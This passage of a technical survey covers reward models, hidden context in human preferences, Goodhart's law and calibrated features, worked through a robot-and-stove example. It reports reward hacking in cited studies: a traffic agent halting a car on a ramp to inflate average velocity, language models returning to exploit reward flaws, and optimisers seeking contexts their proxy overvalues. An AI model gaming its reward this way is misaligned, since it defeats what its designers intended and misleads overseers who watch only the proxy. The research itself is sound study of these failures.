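The theorem assumes that the reward model can score each path separately, without restrictions. A simple reward with fixed weights can't do this, because two paths with the same clearance and efficiency must get the same score. When engineers fit such a reward to comparisons, it matches the average clearance and efficiency of the chosen paths, but not necessarily the number of times each path won. A large neural network comes closer to meeting the assumption.

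### Error that more data cannot remove

A model that can't see the stove can at best predict that people choose the near route 90% of the time. It is wrong about one choice in ten, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help because they don't include the missing information.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, analyse this error for groups of people with different preferences. They assume that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model and supplies at least a minimum share of the judgements on each prompt. Part of a single reward model's loss then comes from randomness in each group's own choices, and a second part measures how far the model's predictions are from each group's probabilities. If two groups have different probabilities for the same pair, a single prediction can't equal both, so the second part can't be zero.

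Their final theorem replaces the second part with a simpler lower bound, based on how much the groups' average win probabilities differ. This bound can be zero even when the groups disagree strongly. For example, if the two answers in each pair are drawn independently and shown in random order, every group's average is exactly 50%. The pair-by-pair comparison of probabilities earlier in the proof doesn't have this weakness. It compares the model with a predictor that is given the judging group's identity, so the error it measures comes from the missing information and would affect any model without it, including one that doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula.

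Shen and colleagues trained a single reward model on pairs from the preference-reversal data of Pitis and colleagues, in which each judgement follows a stated criterion, but withheld the criterion from the model. On new pairs, the model's choices agreed with the labels 88% of the time when the criterion was humour, 84% for storytelling, 42% for factual accuracy and 33% for scientific rigour, the last two being worse than guessing. Several of the nine criteria favour lively writing, so their labels probably outweighed the others. Shen and colleagues had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, which makes the conflict between criteria sharper than in ordinary data.

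How much can this cost the people who use the system? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best achievable average utility with the average that a training method delivers in the worst case. They call the ratio distortion. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

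(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

At β = 5, people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The formula gives about 2.5, so in some populations users get about 40% of the average utility they could have had.

Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If nothing restricts how far training moves the language model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum, when β is large. Developers normally keep the model close to its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β, or be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't indicate how large the distortion is in a typical one.

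Asking the same person the same question several times can recover some of the lost information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that repeated comparisons within one context (one user and one task) make it possible to rank options by average utility. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. Existing data rarely contain such repeats. An early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

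The proof assumes that each repeat is a fresh random choice, but a real person may remember the previous answer and give it again. It also assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the kitchen with a hot weight of 20, the far route leads by 19 points when the stove is hot, and a person would pick the near route about once in 180 million tries. No realistic number of repeats could distinguish a weight of 20 from a weight of 200. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to answer as a different signal of preference strength.

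Even a perfect estimate of average utility would give clearance a single weight for all kitchens. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the loss with a game in which a player picks one of two answers before learning which user will judge it. The best strategy is to pick the more popular answer, so if 51% of users prefer the first, the other 49% are always disappointed. A player who learns the user's identity before choosing never does worse on average, and does better whenever users prefer different answers.

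The same holds for the stove. With a hot weight of 20, a robot that always takes the near route earns an average true reward of 1, and a robot that always takes the far route earns 2. A robot with a thermometer can take the near route past cold stoves and the far route past hot ones, which earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9.

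## How does optimisation turn a wrong weight into a loss?

A wrong weight causes no loss until a system acts on it. A slightly wrong weight often won't change which of two paths a robot chooses. But when the robot can choose among many, it adjusts its route to the weight it has, so almost any error changes the route.

### The loss in the stove example

Suppose the robot can take any route whose clearance d and efficiency e satisfy

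e = 1 − d²/k.

The most direct route has clearance 0 and efficiency 1, and extra clearance costs efficiency at a growing rate. The number k measures how capable the robot is as an optimiser. A robot with a larger k, perhaps because it has a more flexible arm or a better planner, gives up less efficiency for the same clearance. (Clearance and efficiency can now go outside the earlier scale of 0 to 1.)

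The true reward is still w·d + e, where w is 0 for a cold stove and 2 for a hot one. The reward model has a single learned weight, v, so the robot maximises

v·d + 1 − d²/k.

The derivative, v − 2d/k, is zero at d = kv/2. The true reward of that route is 1 + kwv/2 − kv²/4. A robot that knew w would choose d = kw/2 instead and earn 1 + kw²/4. Regret, the true reward lost by acting on the proxy, is the difference:

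regret = k(w − v)²/4.

Doubling the error in the weight therefore quadruples the regret, and doubling the robot's capability doubles it.

Ratings from kitchens in which one stove in ten is hot give v = 0.2, the average weight. With k = 1, the regret is 0.81 when the stove is hot and 0.01 when it is cold, or 0.09 on average. No other single weight does better in these kitchens, because the average of (w − v)² is smallest when v is the average of w. If the robot moves to kitchens where half the stoves are hot, its average regret rises to 0.41. Retraining it there would raise v to 1 and lower the regret to 0.25. So 0.16 of the 0.41 comes from the change of kitchens, and the other 0.25 from using one weight for both hot and cold stoves.

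The table keeps v at 0.2 and makes the robot more capable.

| Capability (k) | Proxy reward | True reward, cold stove | True reward, hot stove | Best possible, hot stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.90 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 | 101 |

### When does true reward fall?

With a cold stove, the best possible true reward is always 1. The robot gets close to this when k is small, but at k = 100 it detours so widely around the stove that its true reward drops to 0. With a hot stove, the regret at k = 100 is far larger, at 81, because the robot keeps too little clearance. Its true reward still goes up, because the clearance it does keep is valuable.

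The true reward can be rewritten as

1 + (kv/4)(2w − v).

For a positive v, true reward falls as k grows only if w is less than v/2, which is 0.1 here. If w is between 0.1 and 0.2, the proxy gives clearance too much weight, but a more capable robot still earns more true reward than a less capable one. If w is above 0.2, the proxy gives clearance too little weight, and the loss is true reward that the robot could have earned but didn't.

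A forgone gain can still be serious, since in a hot kitchen it may mean a burnt gripper. If the robot starts from good behaviour, optimisation can also lower its true reward. Suppose a robot with k = 1 has learned to pass a hot stove at clearance 1, which earns a true reward of 2. Optimising it against the proxy then reduces its clearance to 0.1 and its true reward to 1.19.

The average true reward across the training kitchens is 1.01, 1.10 and 2.00 in the three rows of the table. These values equal the proxy reward because v is the average weight. An engineer who monitored only this average would see an improvement at every step, even though the robot was getting worse in nine kitchens out of ten.

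### Imposed and sought contexts

In these examples, somebody else decides whether the stove is hot, so the context is imposed on the robot. A context is sought if optimisation leads the system to choose or create it because the proxy overvalues what the system can do there.

For example, suppose k also depends on the size of the kitchen. The robot can work in a small kitchen with k = 1 or a large one with k = 100, and both stoves are off. The proxy reward is 1.01 in the small kitchen and 2 in the large one, so the robot goes to the large kitchen and makes long detours around a cold stove. Its true reward there is 0, compared with 0.99 in the small kitchen. A robot that can choose its kitchen will pick a large one every time, even if large kitchens were very rare in the training data.

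*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error has this effect. An agent can pass through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards a goal worth a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy's only error is to give the intermediate state a reward of M/20. If each trip to the goal takes 100 steps, the agent earns M/100 per step by making trips and M/20 per step by staying in the intermediate state. It therefore stays there and never reaches the goal.

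In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the system itself created the condition in which its reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average velocity, which is a reasonable stand-in for commute time as long as every car is moving. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway kept moving and average velocity rose, but the stopped car's passengers made no progress.

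El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a similar concern about recommendation systems, whose suggestions can change what users like. In a simple simulation of a user and a recommender, they show that this feedback can make further optimisation harmful. They conclude that tests on a fixed data set are insufficient, because the data set doesn't change in response to the algorithm.

Goodhart's law is relevant to imposed contexts, although part of the loss comes from ordinary distribution shift, which means that a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Here the stoves change and the reward model doesn't. This change of kitchens accounts for the entire rise in average regret from 0.09 to 0.41, since the robot is equally capable in both cases. But the original 0.09 involves no shift, and both figures are proportional to k. A robot with k close to zero takes almost the same route whatever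 its weight, so it loses almost nothing in any kitchen.

An engineer can measure the two effects separately by changing the mix of kitchens while keeping the robot the same, then improving the robot while keeping the kitchens the same. This doesn't work for sought contexts, because a more capable robot changes the mix of kitchens it works in. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law as separating "benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap". In these terms, a cook who lights a burner causes drift, and the robot that moves to the large kitchen is seeking the gap. For imposed contexts, engineers need judgements from the kitchens where they expect the robot to work, but for sought contexts they need judgements from wherever the robot goes after optimisation, which they may not know in advance.

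### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the extreme case in which the proxy gives some features no weight. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's proxy depends on only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because reducing an omitted attribute always frees some resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

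The paper illustrates its model with a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, optimising it gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

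A further theorem gives conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns on every attribute and some technical conditions are enough to meet the first condition. The stove example doesn't meet the second, because clearance can't go below 0. A robot that gives clearance no weight takes the direct route and earns a true reward of 1, however capable it is. The theorem also doesn't apply to a weight that is too small but positive, such as 0.2 near a hot stove.

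The paper also measures an attribute's importance by its sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute divided by the resources this uses up. In the stove example, the sensitivity of efficiency is always 1 and that of clearance is kw/(2d), which equals w/v at the route the robot chooses. This is 0 for a cold stove and 10 for a hot one, so shifting resources from efficiency to clearance would be very worthwhile when the stove is hot.

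Sensitivity depends on the current state of the world, so a robot's actions can change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a proxy that contains the currently most sensitive attributes is safe as long as the changes to the world are small. The person can then update the proxy and let the robot continue. The guarantee assumes diminishing returns, a robot that never wastes resources, and changes slow enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

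### The geometry of proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises before it falls. It represents a policy, the rule by which an agent acts, as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving the policy in that direction increases the reward. While the policy is inside the shape, moving it in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward, provided the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and this new direction may reduce the true reward.

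Something similar happens with the routes past the stove, although the set of possible routes has a curved edge instead of flat faces. Suppose a robot with k = 100 starts with a wasteful route, with clearance 0 and efficiency 0.5. At first it can improve both, until it reaches the edge at a clearance of about 0.1 and an efficiency of about 1. After that, it can gain clearance only by losing efficiency. If the stove is cold, the true reward rises from 0.5 to about 1, then falls to 0 as the robot continues to a clearance of 10.

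Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to create proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Random blends may not resemble the mistakes designers make, so this figure doesn't show how often real proxies fail.

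One proposed safeguard is a rule for stopping training early. The engineer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops once the proxy's improvement per unit of movement is too small to guarantee that the true reward is still improving. In experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

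In the stove example, the rule would stop the robot at a clearance of about 0.1. The true reward would then stay near 1 when the stove is cold. When it is hot, the true reward would be about 1.2, although continuing to optimise the same faulty proxy would have earned 20. The guarantee also holds only if the engineer's limit is correct in every context. If each reward is a vector of its weights on clearance and efficiency, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 11 degrees for a cold stove and 52 for a hot one. An engineer who had seen only cold stoves might set a limit of 15 degrees, which would give no guarantee for hot ones.

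### Low training error does not guarantee low regret

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but how low it has to be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

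In the large kitchen, the robot's preferred route has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. If that route makes up one in a thousand training examples, its squared error of 4 adds only 0.004 to the average squared error. But a robot that can choose where to work takes that route every time and gets none of the true reward of 1 it could have earned.

A 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues suggests that careful design can't remove the risk entirely. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, reward hacking is inevitable, under mild conditions, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it. Reward hacking here means that the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. For example, with v = 0.2 and a cold stove, gaining one unit of clearance while losing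 0.1 in efficiency raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse one.

### Experiments with wrong weights

Pan and colleagues ran an early test of what happens when designers set weights wrongly. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, and varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The four misweighted proxies put too small a penalty on acceleration or lane changes in traffic, health costs in a pandemic, or jerky movement in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues report that true reward fell for only one of these, the lane-change proxy, where it fell suddenly at a certain network size. True reward fell for four of the other five proxies, which used the wrong measure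 or covered too small an area.

This is roughly what the regret formula would predict, since a modest error in a weight causes little loss until the optimiser is very capable. The Atari proxy supports the same reading. When Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer in a separate test, the true reward rose at first and then fell. But four proxies are a small sample, and none of them tests weights that should change with context.

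More recent work on language models suggests that correcting the weights may not be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards, some for correct answers and others for desirable behaviour. In one run the reward stood at 0.50 while accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model could earn reward for behaviour without getting the answer right, and adjusting the weights only changed which combination of behaviours it exploited. The paper proposes changing the form of the reward instead. Good behaviour should count for little when the answer is wrong, and a sum with fixed weights can't represent that dependence on context.

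The damage also depends on whether the proxy misjudges common or rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a model with a handful of possible outputs and an initial true reward of 0.31. One proxy overvalues poor outputs that the model rarely produces. True reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation against this proxy grows stronger. Another proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. In the kitchen, the reward model makes errors about both cold stoves, which are common, and hot stoves, which are rare.

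Another 2026 paper, *From Rebound to Remedy*, shows that the alternatives to exploiting a flaw matter too. Two small language models solved problems honestly for a period, then returned to exploiting a flaw in the reward. When the researchers made the problems easier, one model never returned to the exploit, but the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit. Harder problems are an imposed context that can make a flaw worth exploiting even if the reward function stays the same.

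Some reward errors are harmless, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which sorts errors by their effect on training, counts some as beneficial. It also identifies a harmful kind that is easy to miss. If a bad output gets a mediocre proxy reward, higher than the model's current average but lower than the best output's, training can stall near the bad output. The model then takes longer to reach the best output, even though the proxy ranks it correctly. Regret calculated from the proxy's optimum, as in the stove example, leaves out this loss.

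### Is harm the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising does harm, is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They claim that a proxy always differs from what developers want, partly because human preferences are vague and depend on context. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that whether over-optimising does harm then depends on the tails of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Nobody can measure these tails, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues think thin tails are unlikely, since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

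The theorems behind this argument don't establish that harm is the default. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases in which the discrepancy can depend on the goal. In the first, both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The correlation between proxy and goal then shrinks towards zero among the highest proxy scores, but the goal keeps improving without limit. In the second, a constructed example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so the risk depends on how the discrepancy relates to the goal as well as on how heavy its tail is.

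Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their case for heavy tails is informal, and not knowing which tail applies doesn't make a heavy one more likely. The case is stronger for systems that can change their environment, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its environment can itself produce heavy tails. If the tail is heavy, even a close proxy may be safe only for mild selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, choosing fewer than about the top 14% of options by proxy score can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

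In the stove example, the outcome depends on the direction of the error. The discrepancy, (v − w)·d, is positive near a cold stove and negative near a hot one, so the same reward model is harmful in one context and merely inadequate in the other. Experimental results are also mixed. True reward fell in only a minority of Karwowski and colleagues' simulations and for about half of Pan and colleagues' proxies.

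If a feature's importance varies with context but its weight in the reward model doesn't, some regret is unavoidable. In the stove example, the average regret is at least k/4 times the variance of the true weight, and it grows with capability. But limiting optimisation is an imperfect remedy for this kind of error because it prevents harm near a cold stove and gives up most of the gain near a hot one, as the early-stopping rule does.

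## Can the effect of context be learned separately from the preference?

Limiting optimisation leaves the wrong weight in place. A more direct remedy is to teach the reward model how context changes a feature's importance. When someone chooses between two paths past a stove, the choice depends on how much the heat changes the importance of clearance and on how much that person cares about safety compared with speed. A robot that had already learned the effect of heat would only have to learn the trade-off between safety and speed for each new user or task. To separate the effect of context from the person's preference, researchers have tried asking people about that effect directly.

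### Contextual reliability

*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of this idea, applied to prediction and imitation rather than rewards. It introduces the problem of learning from data in which different features are reliable in different contexts. In its example, a self-driving car can measure the speed of the car in the next lane. The self-driving car should ignore that speed if the other car runs a red light or slows down to turn left. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a hidden pedestrian, and the self-driving car should brake too.

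Earlier work on robustness sorted features into reliable ones and spurious ones, which match the right answer in the training data but can't be trusted elsewhere. Engineers then trained models to ignore the spurious ones. The speed of cars in the next lane doesn't belong in either group all the time, because a car that always uses it may follow its neighbour through a red light, and one that never does may hit a pedestrian.

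Ghosal and colleagues propose a two-stage method called Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP). In the first stage, people mark which features should count in each example from a small part of the training data. A model learns to predict these marks and fills them in for the remaining examples. In the second stage, the system replaces the features marked as irrelevant in each example with zeros or random noise, and another model learns the task without relying on them. For a new input, the first model selects the features and the second makes the prediction.

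A single model trained on all the data faces a circular problem. To learn when next-lane speed matters, it has to treat crossings as a special case, but its only evidence that crossings are special is that next-lane speed matters there. The human marks solve this by providing separate evidence of when next-lane speed matters. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that people find it easier to say which features matter in a particular scene than to divide a whole data set into contexts in advance.

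They analyse a simple case with two useful features. The first predicts the label equally well in both contexts. The second is an even better predictor in the common context but is negatively correlated with the label in the rare one. Ordinary training relies so heavily on the second feature that it does worse than guessing in the rare context. Training for the worst-case context drops the second feature, which lowers accuracy in the common context. A separate model for each context avoids both mistakes, but it has to learn the first feature again from the few rare examples. The upper bound on its error there is larger than ENP's by a factor of roughly 1/√(1 − p), where p is the share of examples from the common context. If the rare context makes up 1% of the data, that factor is about ten.

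The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Image classification.** The models had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs whose backgrounds usually, but not always, matched the bird. The researchers blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, so that the background became useful in those pictures. ENP was right 72.8% of the time on its worst group of images, compared with 67% for ordinary training. A standard robust method that ignored the context did worse than either, at 60%.
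- **Control.** A simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a speed reading that was unreliable in some places. The car's previous action shows which way it is heading, which helps only where the reading is noisy. ENP scored −139.5. Imitation learning scored −170.4 if it never saw the previous action and −194 if it always did.
- **Driving data.** The models predicted a vehicle's path in recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Crowdworkers had labelled the other road users that a human driver would ignore, and the test scenes left these out. ENP reduced the average prediction error from 0.817 to 0.774.

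The paper summarises these gains as about 6% for images, 15% for control and 5% for driving, although the control scores above imply a gain of about 18%. The image gain is relative to training without context. A conventional method that knew the context of every training image reached 73%, which is no different from ENP, but ENP needed marks on only 10% of the images.

For reward models, ENP has two limitations. First, it switches a feature on or off, while a stove heats up gradually. Second, next-lane speed is evidence about what is happening, and nobody wants to match it for its own sake. Clearance from a stove, by contrast, affects what happens to the gripper, so a robot has to weigh it against other things a person wants.

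### Calibrated features

The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues allow gradual changes in importance. (The latest version of *Context Matters* has the title *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.) The method starts with ordinary features chosen by a designer, such as distance from the stove. Let s be the state, a list of numbers that describes the position of the robot's hand and the surrounding objects, along with the heat of the stove and any other context. If φ(s) is the original feature, the calibrated feature is

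φ′(φ(s), s).

It depends on the original feature and on the whole state, so the same distance can have one value near a cold stove and another near a hot one. The reward is then a sum with fixed weights:

R(s) = θ1·φ′1(φ1(s), s) + … + θn·φ′n(φn(s), s).

Any weight that changes with context can be moved into the feature in this way. The method's contribution is to learn the φ′s and the θs from different questions.

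A small neural network represents each calibrated feature. To train the one for the stove, the researchers show a person two states and ask which better respects stove distance, given each state's context. The person can choose either state or say they are equal. Once the networks are trained, the researchers freeze them and ask ordinary questions about which of two states the person prefers overall. Those answers determine only the weights θ.

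Training on the feature questions uses the Bradley–Terry model with φ′ in place of the reward. The loss for each network is the average over its questions of

ℓ(decided answers) + 10·ℓ("equal" answers) + 0.0001·(sum of squared outputs),

where ℓ is the usual penalty for predicting people's answers badly. The last term keeps the outputs from growing too large. An answer of "equal" pulls the two outputs together, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split only if they match. These answers count ten times as much as the others. They are the most direct way for a person to teach the network that distance has stopped mattering, since a choice between two states always implies that one is better.

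### One stove question

The simulated users in the experiments answered according to a known formula, so it is possible to follow one question from start to finish. Let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the stove is off, every position fully respects the feature and gets a value of 1. Otherwise the value is

(d + 1)² + 2(1 − h)² − 3,

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The table shows what this implies.

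| Heat of the stove | Value is 0 up to a distance of | Value reaches 1 at a distance of |
|---|---|---|
| Off | never 0 | any distance |
| Barely on | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

In this formula, heat mainly changes how far away the robot has to stay, instead of multiplying the distance by a larger number.

Suppose the first state has the robot's hand at a distance of 0.5 from a stove at heat 0.2, and the second has it at 0.8 from a stove at full heat. The first state has a value of 2.25 + 1.28 − 3 = 0.53, and the second has a value of 3.24 + 0 − 3 = 0.24. The user should choose the first state, even though the hand is closer to the stove. The researchers multiplied the difference between the values by 20 before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which made the simulated users fairly consistent. Here, the difference of 0.29 gives a 99.7%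 chance of choosing the first state. Training then raises the network's output for the first state relative to the second.

This calculation doesn't depend on how much weight the user puts on safety. Someone who would accept a long delay to protect the gripper gives the same answer as someone who would accept only a short one, so they can share a calibrated feature and differ only in θ.

### Comparing states in different contexts

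The two states in this question have different stove temperatures. Such pairs can show whether hot kitchens are better or worse than cold ones, which comparisons within one kitchen cannot.

The simple version of the stove example used heat times clearance (h·d) as the calibrated feature. This ranks the paths through any single kitchen correctly, but it doesn't match how people would compare paths through different kitchens. It gives every path past a cold stove a 0, the lowest possible value, although people would say that any distance from a stove that is off is fine. The formula 1 − h(1 − d) fits both kinds of comparison. It equals 1 when the stove is cold and d when it is hot. It differs from h·d by 1 − h, which is the same for every path through a given kitchen, so it ranks those paths in the same order.

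The choice between these formulas matters when the robot can turn the burner on. Suppose the weight is 2 and efficiency is the same in every case. With h·d, the robot gets a reward of 1.6 for passing a hot stove at a clearance of 0.8 and 0 for passing a cold one, so it gains by turning the burner on. With 1 − h(1 − d), it gets 1.6 for the hot stove and 2 for the cold one, so turning the burner on lowers its reward. Asking people about pairs of states with different temperatures can therefore remove an incentive to create the wrong context, if they understand "respect" as the designer intends.

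If a person never made mistakes, these answers would reveal only the order of the combinations of distance and heat. Squaring every value between 0 and 1 preserves that order but changes the trade-offs. In the example, going from 0.53 to 1 is worth about 1.6 times as much as going from 0.24 to 0.53, but about 3.2 times as much after squaring. The two versions therefore imply different acceptable delays for the same extra clearance. The second stage can't correct the difference, because it can only multiply the whole feature by a constant. As with other pairwise comparisons, only the pattern of mistakes distinguishes the two versions. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the error of the learned features sometimes stayed well above zero, which they attribute to comparisons giving an order rather than exact values.

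### Experiments with simulated users

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with three features. In one, the robot carried a block, and the block's weight affected how close it should stay to the table and how far it should stay from a laptop. In another, the fullness of a cup affected how upright it should be and how far it should stay from the laptop. In the third, the sharpness of a utensil affected whether it could point at a person and how close to the person it could be. All three tasks included a stove.

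For the main comparison, the researchers trained shared networks on the ordinary preferences of several simulated users at once. This is a common way to learn a representation that can be reused for a new user, but it doesn't separate the effects of context from the users' priorities. These baselines used 1, 10, 25 or 50 sets of preferences. The researchers allowed each method 100 questions in advance if context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected all three. Each method then learned ten new sets of preferences, and the researchers measured the share of pairs of states that it ranked correctly.

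The table gives the accuracy after five preference questions about the new task.

| Task | Features affected by context | Calibrated features | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | Stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | Stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% |

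The paper's claim of up to 15% higher accuracy comes from the largest gap, about 15 percentage points. When context affected all three features, the gap after five or ten questions was between 4 and 10 points. The larger gaps may have arisen partly because the baselines had to divide their 100 questions among all the sets of preferences; with 50 sets, each received only two. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest this explanation, and the gap narrowed when all methods had 300 questions.

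The paper also claims that calibrated features need a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. This reduction applies only to questions about each new task, not to those asked in advance. Suppose both methods ask 300 questions in advance, and then calibrated features need 5 per task while a baseline needs 50. For one task, the totals are 305 and 350, or about 13% fewer questions with calibrated features. For ten tasks that use the same features, the totals are 350 and 800. The method is therefore most useful for a robot whose tasks change often while the effect of context, such as a hot stove, stays the same.

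The simulated users also fit the method's assumptions exactly. Their rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, and a single aspect of the context affected each feature. The results show how quickly the method learns when these assumptions hold, but the experiments didn't test features that interact, as speed and clearance do near a hot stove. The method could in principle represent that interaction if the state included the robot's speed, because a calibrated feature can depend on the whole state.

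### Do people agree about context?

Twelve people then tried to teach the robot their own preferences. Each answered 100 questions about how the heat of the stove should affect the hand's distance from it, and 100 about how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. For each feature, the researchers trained three versions, using the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. The participants looked at coloured maps of these versions and of the original feature, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each matched what they wanted.

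On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating was 12.3 for the original feature, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. All three trained versions were rated significantly higher than the original feature, and most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. The ranking of the stove versions was less clear, since participants ranked the version trained on 25 answers no higher, on average, than the original.

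Before answering the questions, the participants described their preferences in writing. For the stove, seven of the twelve wanted more distance at higher heat, and the other five each wanted something different. One wanted the robot to stay at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on at all. Another wanted more distance at higher heat except when the robot held a spatula. For the utensil, six people shared a general preference, two shared a more specific one, and four had their own. One reviewer sorted these short descriptions, so the exact counts matter less than the variety. The researchers had also told participants in general terms which context to think about, which might have made their descriptions more alike.

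This variety limits how widely a calibrated feature can be shared. The effect of context may stay the same for one person across many tasks, even as the preference varies, but different people disagree about that effect too. If engineers pooled the answers of all twelve participants, the identity of the person answering would become a hidden context, and the learned feature would blend the participants' rules into one that none of them had in mind. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest starting from a common preference and then adapting it to each user.

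The study shows that people can teach one feature at a time and recognise the result. It didn't test whether they could then weight the features against each other, and it compared the trained versions of a feature only with the original. The participants judged maps rather than a robot's behaviour.

### When the feature should stop mattering

The learned features were wrong in the usual introductory example, a stove that is switched off. Distance from the stove should not have mattered, but the simulated version of the method still gave some positions higher values than others. It made the same mistake with an empty cup. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues explain that randomly chosen pairs can miss important parts of the range of possible states.

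The formula for the simulated users shows why the cold stove is so easy to miss. Distance is irrelevant only when the heat is exactly 0. Even at the slightest heat, the value ranges from 0 to 1 depending on distance. The researchers drew the heat at random from a continuous range, so a stove that was completely off would almost never have appeared. The network was trained on many stoves that were barely on, and it treated a stove that was off in nearly the same way. In the study with people, the heat had only eight settings, including off, and the researchers didn't see this failure.

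The accuracy figures would hardly reveal the mistake, because the test states came from the same random draw and contained almost no cold stoves either. In a real kitchen, the stove is cold for most of the day.

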